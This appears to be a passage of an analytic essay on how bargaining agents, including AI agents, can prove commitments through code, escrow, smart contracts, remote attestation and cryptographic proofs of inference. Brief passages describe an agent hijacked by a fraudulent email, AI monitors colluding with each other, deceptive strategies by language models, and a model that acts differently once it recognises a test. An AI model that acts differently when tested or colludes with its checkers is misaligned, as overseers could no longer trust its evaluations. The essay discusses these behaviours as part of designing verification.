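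The same book calls the unraveling argument the "full disclosure principle". As Peppet quotes it, when some people gain by revealing a favourable trait, others are forced to reveal that theirs is less favourable. Applied to emotions, the principle suggests that if trustworthy people can show that they would feel guilty about cheating, people who don't show this will look less trustworthy.

The reasoning doesn't fit exactly, because people can't decide to blush the way a seller decides to publish a test result. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, observes that a blush can expose a lie, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage where trust matters. The advantage comes partly from being unable to hide the evidence. Unraveling depends on silence being a decision to withhold something, but a calm face may not be a decision. The principle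 applies better to people who can choose whether to let others look closely, for example by agreeing to meet in person.

In Frank's 1987 model, people's tastes develop according to how well they help people bind themselves to actions that will later seem unattractive. This is closer to the case in which demanders choose to be bound, although people who develop a conscience this way may never have decided to have one.

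Frank also doesn't expect dishonest people to disappear. According to Collins's (2012) review of his book, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank shows how honest people and cheats can persist together. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check, so a cheat would do well. If nearly everyone cheated, the few honest people would take great trouble to find each other and would benefit from trading together.

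The delivery example can show why checking allows some cheats to remain. Suppose a seller can't present a proof, but the buyer can pay 5 to find out whether that seller is bound. Checking saves the buyer from losing 50 to an unbound seller, so it is worth doing when

50(1 − q) > 5, that is, when q < 0.9.

When more than 90% of sellers are bound, buyers stop checking. Unbound sellers then make 50 on each sale while bound ones make 20, so more sellers choose not to be bound. When the share falls below 90%, buyers check again and unbound sellers earn nothing. The market therefore tends to return to about 90% bound. If fewer than one seller in six were bound, checking wouldn't be worth the 5 it costs either, and buyers would walk away. If sellers supplied free proofs, buyers could identify every unbound seller without paying to check.

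Frank's explanation also depends on emotions being hard to fake, and Collins is not fully convinced that they are. He points out that many psychopaths can seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail mainly because people eventually find them out, in which case reputation would matter more than the emotional signal.

Commitment to a group may be harder to fake under time pressure. In three experiments with more than 2,200 people, the research group LEVYNA found that expensive signals of commitment separated cooperative people from selfish ones more clearly when participants had to decide quickly. A signal may therefore be less informative when selfish people have time to work out whether sending it would benefit them.

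Others reject the game theory behind Frank's account. The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank has to be read as endorsing a version of "constrained maximization", which the philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986. Roughly, a rational person can adopt a disposition to cooperate with similar people and then act on it even when cheating would pay more. The article considers the criticism of this idea devastating and asks how much of Frank's theory can survive without it. It is hard to explain why someone who could gain by cheating wouldn't reconsider when the time came. A demander that forfeits more than 50 by settling doesn't raise this problem, because refusing is still its best choice when the responder holds out.

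## What can code, escrow and attestation prove?

So far, bound demanders in the division of 100 have been able to prove their commitment perfectly. Real agents have only imperfect proofs. They can publish the code that makes their decisions, put money at risk, have a processor report which software it is running, or prove mathematically that a particular model wrote a particular message. Each method establishes a fact about the agent, but to infer from that fact whether the demander will refuse 50, the responder has to trust something it hasn't checked.

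### Programs that read each other

Programs can read each other's code, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses this to show how code can support a commitment. In its example, two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that programmer gets 0 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each programmer does better by keeping their disk private whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.

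Suppose each programmer can instead submit a program that reads the other's before it chooses. Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts, shares if they are identical, and otherwise keeps the disk private. If both programmers submit it, both get 3. If one submits something else, the other's program keeps its disk private, and the one who switched gets at most 1. Neither programmer can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

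Tennenholtz proved that the same device can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the division of 100, both the 70–30 split and the even split would qualify if the responder could submit a program too. The demander could submit a program that always refuses less than 70, or the responder could submit one that always holds out for an even split. Readable code can therefore make a commitment believable without determining which side gets to make one.

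Matching exact copies is fragile, since one extra space would end the cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more tolerant program, which searches for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) showed that two copies of it cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

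Programs can also run each other instead of looking for proofs. Two programs that always did this would never finish, so the programs in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) sometimes cooperate without running the other program. If they do so 5% of the time, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average.

The demander's program could be just one line that rejects any offer below 70, and a responder that can read code would immediately see what it does. Longer programs are harder to judge, and Rice's theorem implies that no general method can predict every program's behavior from its text. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) points out that checking whether one program is an exact copy of another avoids this problem, because it only compares their texts.

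The demander may also write its code to mislead. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs, and found deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

### Is this the program that will act?

A demander could show the responder a stubborn program and then run a flexible one. Tennenholtz rules this out by having both players give their programs to one computer, which compares the files and then runs those same files. Two companies running agents on their own servers have no such computer. Critch and his co-authors also assume that each side can see the other's true operating procedures. Clifton suggests that AGIs could let others inspect copies of them, but whoever receives a copy would still have to know that it is a true one.

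The code might also change after inspection, a weakness that *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes in commitments of this kind. As a partial remedy, *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes identifying an agent by a cryptographic fingerprint of its program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program. Each output comes with a proof that the program with that fingerprint produced it, and an altered program can't generate a valid proof.

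This ties a message to a program, but the demander can still accept 50 through a different program. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can guarantee that an agent is unique. The demander's owner could also step in. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have already impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

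The responder therefore needs to know that only the stubborn program has authority to accept an offer. One way to arrange this is to give that program the only key that can sign an agreement. The responder couldn't confirm this from a perfect copy of the program, because the key is not part of the code.

### Reading a neural network

Most current AI agents make their decisions with a language model, whose weights are billions of numbers. A responder that received all the weights could run the model, but it has no general way to predict from them how the model will answer every possible offer. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so proving what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. An agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which can be changed without changing the weights.

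The responder can test the model instead. Suppose it offers a copy of the model an even split 20 times and gets 20 refusals. An agent that refused less than 86% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of refusing all 20 times. The responder yields once it puts the chance of refusal at 40%, so 20 refusals would be ample evidence if the real negotiation were just like the tests. But the demander could change the conditions for the real negotiation, for example by adding a line to the system prompt. A model that can recognise a test might also refuse during the test and settle afterwards.

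Duclaux and colleagues model this kind of partial knowledge. In practice, they write, an agent may only be able to send queries to another, or may know little more than which family of models it belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. (The cooperation in question is collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, so the authors regard transparency as something a designer may want to limit.)

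### Putting money at risk

With escrow, the responder doesn't need to understand how the agent works, because a deposit changes what the agent stands to gain. Suppose the demander places a deposit d with a third party and forfeits it if it accepts less than 70. Settling for an even split then brings it 50 − d, and refusing still brings 0. As with any forfeit, the deposit binds it only if

50 − d < 0, that is, when d > 50.

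A deposit of 40 would still leave a gain of 10 from settling. A responder who confirmed that the money exists and that the forfeiture rule is airtight should still hold out, because the deposit is too small to deter settling.

The demander needs a larger deposit if the responder can offer any amount. A deposit binds the demander to refuse only offers smaller than the deposit, whatever figure the demander announces. A demander with 55 at stake would refuse 50 but accept 56, because it would still have 1 left after losing the deposit. The responder could then keep 44 instead of 30. The deposit must be at least 70 to make the demander refuse every offer below 70.

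The responder also has to know that the same deposit isn't backing other demands. If a demander uses one deposit of 60 to back demands on two responders and both hold out, it can settle with them for a total of 100, forfeit the 60 and keep 40.

Escrow can support a promise in two ways. First, the seller can place a deposit d in escrow. In the delivery example, the seller earns 20 if it delivers. If it keeps the buyer's 50 without delivering, it forfeits the deposit and gets 50 − d, so it delivers if d is above 30. Second, the buyer can place its 50 in escrow until the goods arrive. The seller then earns 20 by delivering and nothing otherwise, so it doesn't have to deposit anything.

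Where the forfeited money goes matters too. Suppose a third party would receive a deposit of 60 if the demander settled. If the demander refuses an even split, the third party gets nothing. But if the third party agrees to take only 10, the demander can accept 50 and keep 40, so both are better off. A responder that expects them to make this deal will hold out. This is close to the weakness Schelling noticed in his house buyer's bet, and it disappears if the escrow destroys the forfeited money. If the demander secretly controls the account that receives the money, it has put nothing at risk.

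Even a well-designed deposit shows only that settling would be a mistake. The agent might still settle and lose the money because it misread an offer or followed an instruction hidden in a message. To rely on the deposit, the responder must assume that the agent, or whoever controls it, understands the penalty and wants to avoid it.

### Who can cancel the contract?

Escrow needs a holder that follows the rules. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold assets and release them under conditions set in its code, could fill this role. According to *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, once a smart contract is deployed, its creator no longer controls how it runs, and on most blockchains anyone can read it. A responder can therefore see both the deposit and the rule for forfeiting it.

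But the rule may contain exceptions. A developer can include a function that lets an administrator pause the contract or withdraw the funds, or can have the contract delegate its decisions to a second program that the administrator can replace. Before relying on the deposit, a responder should find out who has such powers and when the demander can take its money back. The people who run the blockchain can also intervene, though they are unlikely to do so over a division of 100. In 2016, Ethereum users adopted a change to its ledger that reversed a theft of about $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund.

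A right to cancel can be a sensible safeguard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts so that agents can make enforceable promises. For high-value deals, it also recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators, so that a party can contest or undo an agreement that someone has exploited. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent change to Ethereum that lets an account owner give an agent limited authority and later revoke it. This protects owners from their agents' errors. But if a demander can revoke its agent's authority and accept 50 instead, it isn't bound to its demand.

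A smart contract must also be able to detect whether the demander broke its commitment. The two sides could agree on 70 and have the demander pay 20 back through another account. The result would be an even split, but the contract would record a payment of 70 and return the deposit. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that smart contracts are useless without a reliable digital connection to the facts they depend on. The same problem arises when a seller promises to deliver physical goods, because someone has to report to the contract that they arrived.

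Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 agent registrations across 16 blockchains under ERC-8004, a standard for agent identity that went live on Ethereum in January 2026. They found that the money moving through these systems was still limited. The standard also provides for records of an agent's reputation and of checks on its work, but registering doesn't bind an agent to anything.

### Asking the processor what it is running

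Remote attestation can remove much of the doubt about which program is running. The responder first sends a random number, so the demander can't reuse an old report. The demander's processor loads the program into a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, and computes a fingerprint of the code. It then signs a report containing the fingerprint and the random number, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The responder checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.

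*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that a successful check confirms that the expected code is running on genuine hardware with known firmware and security updates. The enclave also protects the program from the machine's operator, who could otherwise alter it unseen. In a 2025 industry survey cited in the paper, 18% of organisations had the technology in production and another 57% were testing it. Some graphics processors now support it, so a whole language model can run under its protection.

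The responder still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Forough and colleagues list information leaks through timing and similar signals as an open problem for language models. Published physical attacks have also weakened some enclaves.

A larger difficulty is that proving which software is running doesn't prove that the agent will refuse. An attestation report may identify the model's weights and the program around them, but the model's answer also depends on messages that arrive later. For example, the owner could tell it that any deal is better than none. Otsuka and colleagues write that a related kind of credential "authenticates the container and not the content".

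### A gate in front of the agent

The responder learns more from attestation when the software is simple enough to understand. The demander could place a short program between its language model and the outside world that won't sign any agreement below 70. The responder could then read the program, use attestation to check that it is running, and ignore the model, because the program would block the agreement even if the model decided to accept 50.

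Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) develop a general version of this idea in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. Two parties write their agreement in a formal language. The agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, and both parties check the sandbox's software by remote attestation. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the agreement. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Because checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, the part that everyone has to trust can stay small.

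In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. Later, the agent receives a fraudulent email with instructions to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the fraud to block these actions.

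The €300 fee stays in escrow throughout. When the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the money without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund. The paper proves these guarantees for any agent, including a hijacked one, but its proof covers only the case of one agent under one contract.

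A gate can stop an agent from doing something but can't make it do anything. A gate therefore works well for a demander's commitment not to accept less than 70. A seller's promise to deliver is harder to secure, because the Airlock can prevent forbidden actions and withhold payment but can't produce the goods.

The demander's gate also has to be the only way to sign an agreement. If the owner can switch off the machine and sign from another one, the program the responder verified doesn't bind the owner. The signing key therefore has to stay inside the enclave, and the program must have no instruction that releases it.

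### Proving the computation itself

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output, without special hardware. The agent's operator first publishes a commitment to the weights. In cryptography, "commitment" has a narrower meaning than in bargaining. It is a short string that fixes the weights, so that nobody can swap them later without detection. The operator then runs the model and produces a proof that those weights, given a particular prompt and source of randomness, yield exactly the stated output.

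Until recently, this was too slow for practical use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds for each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) would take more than 18 days to prove if each token needed its own pass.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports much faster results. Its system covers a whole sequence with one proof instead of proving each token separately. On a single graphics processor, it took 92.5 seconds to prove the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens, at an estimated cost of 6.4 cents. This is 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's software takes to run the same tokens. The proof is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

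These proofs apply to a modified model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary from machine to machine, so Solberg replaces it with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same answer. In one test, the modified model's first choice of token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A proof about the modified model doesn't guarantee how the original would behave, so an operator has to use the modified model in the real negotiation.

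Solberg warns that proofs like his would reveal a private model's weights after about 20,000 uses. He describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and has proved outputs of a model with about 400 billion parameters, using about 16 billion for each token. Its proofs are smaller than his, at 18.8 megabytes, but by default each one checks a single token. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choices a model makes while writing, and its commitment to the weights can serve only a limited number of batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, masks the weights afresh in every proof so that its secrecy guarantee has no such limit. Solberg is describing a competing system, and neither his tests nor the FlashProve test he describes used one of today's leading commercial models.

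Methods that need less computation also check less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that commits to a record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, where an earlier system needed 388 seconds to prove the entire run of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The new method reveals and checks values along a path through the network, so it doesn't give the same assurance as a proof of the entire run.

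Many agents use another company's model over the internet. Grigor and colleagues found that a notarised record of that connection was the most practical proof for such agents when the exchange contains secrets. A notarised request usually takes less than three times as long as an ordinary one. The record shows that the message came from the model's provider, but the responder has to trust the provider to have run the right model.

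### From one answer to a commitment

A proof of computation covers only one output, so it can't by itself prove a commitment about what an agent will do in the future. The demander could prove that its model refuses when it reads the words "I offer you 50". The responder still wouldn't know how the model reacts to a politer wording, or whether the demander will let the model decide.

The demander can also run the model repeatedly and send only the answer it likes. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent an operator from suppressing outputs in this way. If a model refuses an even split nine times in ten and its owner quietly runs it ten times, there is a 65% chance that the model will accept at least once. Every message the responder receives would be genuine, but the owner could settle whenever it wanted to.

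Solberg's system closes this gap by deriving the model's random choices from a number the client supplies, so a second run on the same prompt would give the same answer. The responder would still have to prevent anyone from accepting the offer by other means or running the model on a different prompt.

Proofs of computation are therefore best suited to promises about how an agent will reach a decision. A company might promise to use a particular model to settle a dispute, or to serve customers the model they paid for. Customers can check the proof for each answer as it arrives and stop paying if one fails.

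### What lies outside the proof

With all these methods, the verifier can check only part of the system. Forough and colleagues point out that an enclave may protect a model while the agent's memory, tools and messages to other agents remain outside it. In the travel contract, the Airlock guarantees that every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7. The rating comes from a language model that the two parties chose when they signed, and the family has to trust that it rates hotels well.

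Combining methods can cover more of the code's surroundings. Attestation can show that a gate is running, the gate can hold the only signing key, and a deposit can discourage the owner from trying to bypass it. The owner is usually the hardest part to cover, because they may also act through other accounts, other agents or a telephone. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two ways to make sure that a commitment still holds after an agent has made it. It can be built so that cryptography guarantees it, or somebody can watch for violations and punish them. The second is often the only option for actions outside the machine, and it depends on somebody noticing the violation.

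The responder also has to decide whether the checked rule is the one it cares about. A gate that blocks signatures on offers below 70 still allows an offer of 70 with 20 to be returned later. The buyer of a promise can ask for a better rule before paying, but the target of a demand gets only the proof the demander chose to build.

| Means | What it can prove | What the verifier must assume | Commitments it suits |
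|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | How a short, readable program responds to each offer | This program will make the decision, and nobody can act in its place | Simple rules between programs that run on a shared, trusted computer |
| Escrow | Breaking the commitment would cost a known amount | The cost exceeds the gain, nobody can cancel or refund it, the holder can detect a breach, and the agent wants to avoid the loss | Demands and promises about money, or about events that a contract can observe |
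| Remote attestation | A genuine processor is running a particular program | The hardware is secure, the program's behaviour is known, and no other route to an agreement exists | Promises not to do something, enforced by a small gate that holds the signing key |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | Fixed weights produced this output from this prompt | The same model will decide next time, on an agreed prompt and with randomness that its owner can't choose | Promises to use a particular model or to let it decide |

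## What if a proof covers only part of the commitment or can be forged?

Real proofs leave part of an agent's arrangements unchecked, so some unbound demanders may be able to show the same evidence as bound ones. They might sign a hidden second contract, forge the evidence, or run many tests and show only the best results. The responder can still rely on a proof if few unbound demanders can do this. The figures for demanders and sellers are again illustrative.

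### What each type can show

Economists model limited proof by specifying which messages each type of agent can send. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) let the set of available messages, M(t), depend on the agent's true type, t. In cheap talk, M(t) is the same for every type. With full verifiability, every type has a message that no other type can send. Verifiability is *partial* when some type can send every message that another type can, and so can always pass for that type.

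The market still unravels if only better types can pass for worse ones, as when a seller of quality 5 stays silent just as a seller of quality 1 can. Unraveling here requires every type t to have a message in M(t) that no worse type can send. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez, in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, define a class of games in which an equilibrium with full disclosure exists exactly when the evidence is rich enough in a related sense.

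Unraveling also depends on the agents' preferences. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) describes a condition under which every message has a "worst-case type", and anyone able to send the message would rather have the other side know their true type than mistake them for that one. Demanders meet this condition, because a bound demander gets 70 if the responder recognises it and 0 if the responder takes it for unbound and holds out. If unraveling fails here, the problem is therefore with the evidence.

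### A deposit with a rebate

*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) gives the example of an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin. If he has the coin, he can prove it by showing it, but he can't prove that he doesn't have it, because nobody can search every place he might have hidden it.

Contracts are like the coin. Suppose a demander proves that it has placed 60 in escrow and that the money will go to a third party if it settles for less than 70. In a private letter, the third party has promised to return 20 of anything it receives. Only 40 is really at stake, so settling for an even split brings the demander

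50 − 60 + 20 = 10,

while refusing brings 0. The demander will settle, although everything it showed the responder was true. Any rebate above 10 would have the same effect.

| Demander | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Deposit of 60, no rebate (bound) | Nothing, or the deposit |
| Deposit of 60, rebate of 20 (unbound) | Nothing, the deposit, or the deposit and the letter |
| No deposit (unbound) | Nothing |

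The demander with the rebate can send every message that the bound demander can. A good seller can stand out by showing an extra test result, but the bound demander differs by lacking a document that the other demander has, so being free to show everything doesn't help it. Bull and Watson call evidence "normal" when each type has some maximal evidence that proves everything its other evidence could prove. They think this is common in practice, and it holds here, but the bound demander's maximal evidence is a deposit that the other demander can also show.

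The third party can afford to pay the rebate because it receives the 60. The demander's parent company would have no reason to offer the 20, because it and the demander together would lose 60 by settling and gain only 50. Destroying forfeited money therefore removes the most likely source of a secret deal, as well as preventing a later deal over the deposit.

The responder can still yield when some deposits have rebates. Suppose 20 demanders in 100 are bound and 30 of the other 80 have a deposit with a rebate. The responder then sees 50 deposits, of which 20 are binding. That share is exactly the 0.4 it needs to yield, so it yields to all 50. With one more rebate it would hold out, and the bound demanders would get 0 instead of 70. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) describes a general procedure for finding such groups when all senders want the same thing. The procedure removes one group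 of types at a time, each with evidence that no other remaining type can produce, until no types are left.

But demanders can choose whether to arrange a rebate, so a very small cost can decide whether the proof works. While the responder yields to everyone with a deposit, the rebate makes no difference, since the demander gets 70 either way. If one responder in a hundred held out by mistake, the rebate would be worth 0.1 on average, because the demander would have 10 instead of 0 in that one case. If the private letter cost less than 0.1, every demander with a deposit would want one, and the responder would stop yielding. If it cost more, no demander would want one, and the deposit would remain convincing.

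### Can a hidden contract commit anyone?

Economists have studied this problem in games where people hire others to act for them. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the terms of the hiring contracts, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the only stable outcome of the game.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether an employer's contract with an agent works as a commitment when the opponent can't see it. He argued that such contracts don't change which outcomes are Nash equilibria if everyone knows that the employer and agent can solve the usual problems of employment by contract and that they have the same preferences over income and effort. An employer can't influence an opponent by rewriting a contract the opponent never sees, so it does best to have the agent respond as the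 employer itself would want to.

Katz thought real cases would usually fall outside these conditions. A contract term meant only to motivate an agent or share risk can also commit the agent in dealings with others. For example, a firm that can't observe how hard its negotiator works might pay the negotiator only for deals above 60. The negotiator then has no reason to accept 50. The responder can have some confidence in such a term even without seeing a full list of the firm's contracts, because the firm would lose something by undoing it.

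Katz's result also doesn't settle what happens when one side moves after the other, as the demander does when it accepts or refuses an even split. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) analyses a game in which player 1 can offer player 2 either $1 or $5 out of $6. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. On its own, player 2 would accept $1, so player 1 offers $1.

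Now player 2 can pay to hire an agent. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and a weak one rewards it for accepting either offer. Player 1 sees that player 2 has hired an agent but doesn't see the contract. Offering $1 leaves player 1 with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering $5 always leaves player 1 with $1. Player 1 should therefore offer $5 if the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough.

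Two kinds of equilibrium follow. In the first, player 2 hires nobody, because player 1 would suspect any agent of being weak. In the second, player 2 hires an agent that is tough at least 80% of the time, and receives $5. Koçkesen and Ok find the second more reasonable, since player 2 would gain nothing by paying for an agent that player 1 knew to be weak. The responder could reason similarly about a demander that paid to arrange a deposit. But that reasoning is less secure against a bluffer, because a weak agent brings player 2 just as much as a tough one if player 1 believes it is tough.

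Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also find that hidden delegation can help, depending on whether the agent receives incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

These commitments are weaker if the people who signed a contract can change it later. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out that when carrying out a threat would hurt the person who made it, there is something to gain from cancelling the contract. If the two parties can renegotiate easily, they will do so as soon as the opponent defies the threat, and the contract has no effect on the game.

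They also show that a third party's ignorance can prevent a contract from being renegotiated. In their example, player 2 has promised to pay a third party less if it rejects player 1's offer, so it no longer loses by rejecting a low offer. After receiving a low offer, player 2 would like to change the contract and accept. But player 2 would ask for the same change after a high offer, in order to pay less, and the third party can't see which offer was made. The third party therefore refuses, and player 2 stays committed.

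The deposit of 60 lacks this protection. The third party receives money only if the demander settles below 70, so it can safely agree to a rebate without knowing whether the responder yielded. If the responder yielded, agreeing costs the third party nothing, and if the responder held out, the rebate may lead to a settlement that pays the third party 40.

A model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, which Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, is closer to the rebate. In it, one side publishes a contract and can then secretly change it. Whether the published contract still has any effect depends on how each side's choice affects the other's incentives and payoffs.

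### When some proofs are forged

A forged proof affects the responder in the same way as a genuine deposit with a secret rebate. Suppose all bound demanders show a proof, and a share f of unbound demanders can forge it for free. As with bare claims, the responder yields when

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8f) ≥ 0.4, that is, when f ≤ 0.375.

Until f reaches 0.375, bound demanders and forgers all get 70, and forgeries lower the responder's average, which is 46 − 16f. It falls from 46 when nobody can forge to 40 when f is 0.375, where the responder does no better than it did before proofs existed. Beyond 0.375, the responder holds out against everyone, and the bound demanders get nothing.

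Once some proofs are forged, the rarity of bound demanders matters a great deal, although it didn't with a perfect proof. If p is the share of demanders that are bound, the limit on f is 1.5p / (1 − p).

| Demanders that are bound | Largest share of unbound demanders that can forge before proof stops working |
|---|---|
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% |

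Forgery also makes the rule of assuming the worst case that fits the evidence unusable. If even one unbound demander could have forged a proof, the worst case that fits any proof is that the demander is unbound, so a responder following the rule would never yield. To use proofs as evidence, the responder has to estimate how common forgery is, and that may change quickly. A stolen signing key or a published attack on a processor could let many demanders forge proofs at once.

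Asking for two proofs helps if they can't both be forged the same way. If half of unbound demanders can forge each proof, and those who can forge one are no more or less likely to be able to forge the other, only a quarter can forge both. That is within the 37.5% limit, although neither proof would be enough by itself. The second proof adds nothing if both rely on the same key.

A proof can also work if forging it is possible but expensive. An unbound demander gains at most 20 from a forgery, by getting 70 instead of 50, so it won't pay more than that for one. If forging a proof cost 5, every unbound demander would forge if the responder always yielded to proof, and none would if it never did. In equilibrium, three in eight unbound demanders forge, and the responder yields to a proof one time in four. Bound demanders then average 17.5, which is better than nothing but far below the 70 that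 a perfect proof would bring. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work assumes either that senders can withhold information but can't lie, or that talk is cheap; costly forgery falls between these two assumptions.

The responder may also lack the time to check a whole claim. Carroll and Egorov study a receiver who can verify only one aspect of what a sender knows, but can choose which one after hearing the sender's message. For example, an insurer might inspect only part of a customer's claim to pay quickly.

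In the division of 100, suppose a demander makes four statements about its deposit, and an unbound demander has to lie in one of them. If the responder checks one statement at random, it will miss the lie three times in four. That is twice the share of successful forgeries that the responder can tolerate, so a passed check shouldn't persuade it. The liar also risks little, because it can still settle for 50 if caught. Lying gains 20 three times in four, so a penalty would make honesty the better choice only if the liar lost more than 60 when caught.

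### Showing only the favourable results

A demander can mislead the responder without forging anything by choosing which evidence to show. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that runs one experiment in public and may then run others in private, revealing only the results it likes. Their main example is drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved. They cite a finding that only about 41% of 4,209 trials due to report to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019 did so within the required year.

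Suppose the sender gets 0 if the receiver thinks a drug is less than one-third likely to be good, 2 if between one-third and two-thirds, and 3 if more than two-thirds. After a public trial, the receiver thinks the probability is one-half, so the sender gets 2. The sender could then run a conclusive private trial and publish the result only if the drug turned out to be good. It would get 3 for a good drug and, if the receiver suspected nothing, still get 2 for a bad one. A receiver that knows this might treat the lack of a second published result as bad news and trust the first trial less. If the public trial had put the probability at three-quarters, the sender would already get 3 and have no reason to look for more evidence.

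The problem disappears if the receiver knows how many private experiments the sender can run. The sender can then run that many uninformative experiments and publish them all, which proves it has hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the number, the sender may do worse in every equilibrium than if it could promise to run no further experiments. In settings like the drug example, the sender can do worse only when the best public experiment sometimes leaves it with something to gain from further evidence.

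The same problem affects tests of an AI agent. Twenty refusals in 20 tests are strong evidence that the agent will refuse an even split. But an agent that refuses only half the time has a better than even chance of refusing at least 20 times in 40 tests, and its owner can delete the other 20 results, so the responder needs to know how many tests were run. If an attested program numbered every run, the owner could prove that none was missing, but only for runs inside that program.

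Counting could also help with hidden contracts. The demander can't prove in general that it has no rebate. But suppose courts and escrow programs recognised only contracts in a public register, and the register gave each agent three places. A demander could fill all three with other contracts and show them to the responder, which would prove that it had no enforceable rebate. A third party that the demander trusted could still pay a rebate without an enforceable contract.

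Some owners may be honest and show every result. In Jiang's model, the receiver discounts an honest sender's message less, so strategic senders have a reason to include some evidence that seems unfavourable. An owner might report 19 refusals and one settlement because a perfect record would look edited.

### Doing just enough to pass

Partial proof may work better when agents choose their commitments. In a worked example from Escudé's paper on covert learning, the receiver can infer what a coarse proof leaves out when the sender chose what to learn.

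A fact is either high or low, and the receiver initially thinks the probability that it is high is 1/3. The sender earns 0 if the receiver's probability stays below 2/5, 1 if it reaches 2/5 but not 4/5, and 3 if it reaches 4/5. The sender can investigate privately, then either stay silent or prove only that its own probability that the fact is high is at least 1/2.

If the receiver took this proof to mean 4/5, the sender could choose an investigation that ended at 4/5 five times in twelve and at 0 otherwise, and earn 1.25 on average. But an investigation that ended at 1/2 two times in three and at 0 otherwise would produce the same proof more often, and the sender would earn 2 on average. The receiver can't see which investigation the sender chose, so it expects the weaker one and takes the proof to mean 1/2. The sender then earns only 2/3 on average. The receiver ends up knowing exactly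 what the sender found, and the sender would have done better to investigate in public.

A demander might treat a certificate in the same way. Suppose the certificate guarantees a deposit of at least 40 after all rebates, and a larger deposit ties up more money. The demander has no reason to deposit more than 40, so the responder should assume the deposit is exactly 40. That isn't enough to prevent a settlement at 50, so the responder should hold out. If the certificate guaranteed at least 51, the demander would deposit exactly 51 and the responder would yield. In both cases the certificate gives only a minimum, but the responder can work out the actual deposit.

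This suggests that Escudé's result still holds when the certificate would change the responder's decision even if the responder interpreted it as sceptically as possible. A deposit of 60 that may come with a hidden rebate does not meet this condition, because a fully sceptical responder would assume that the demander gets all of it back.

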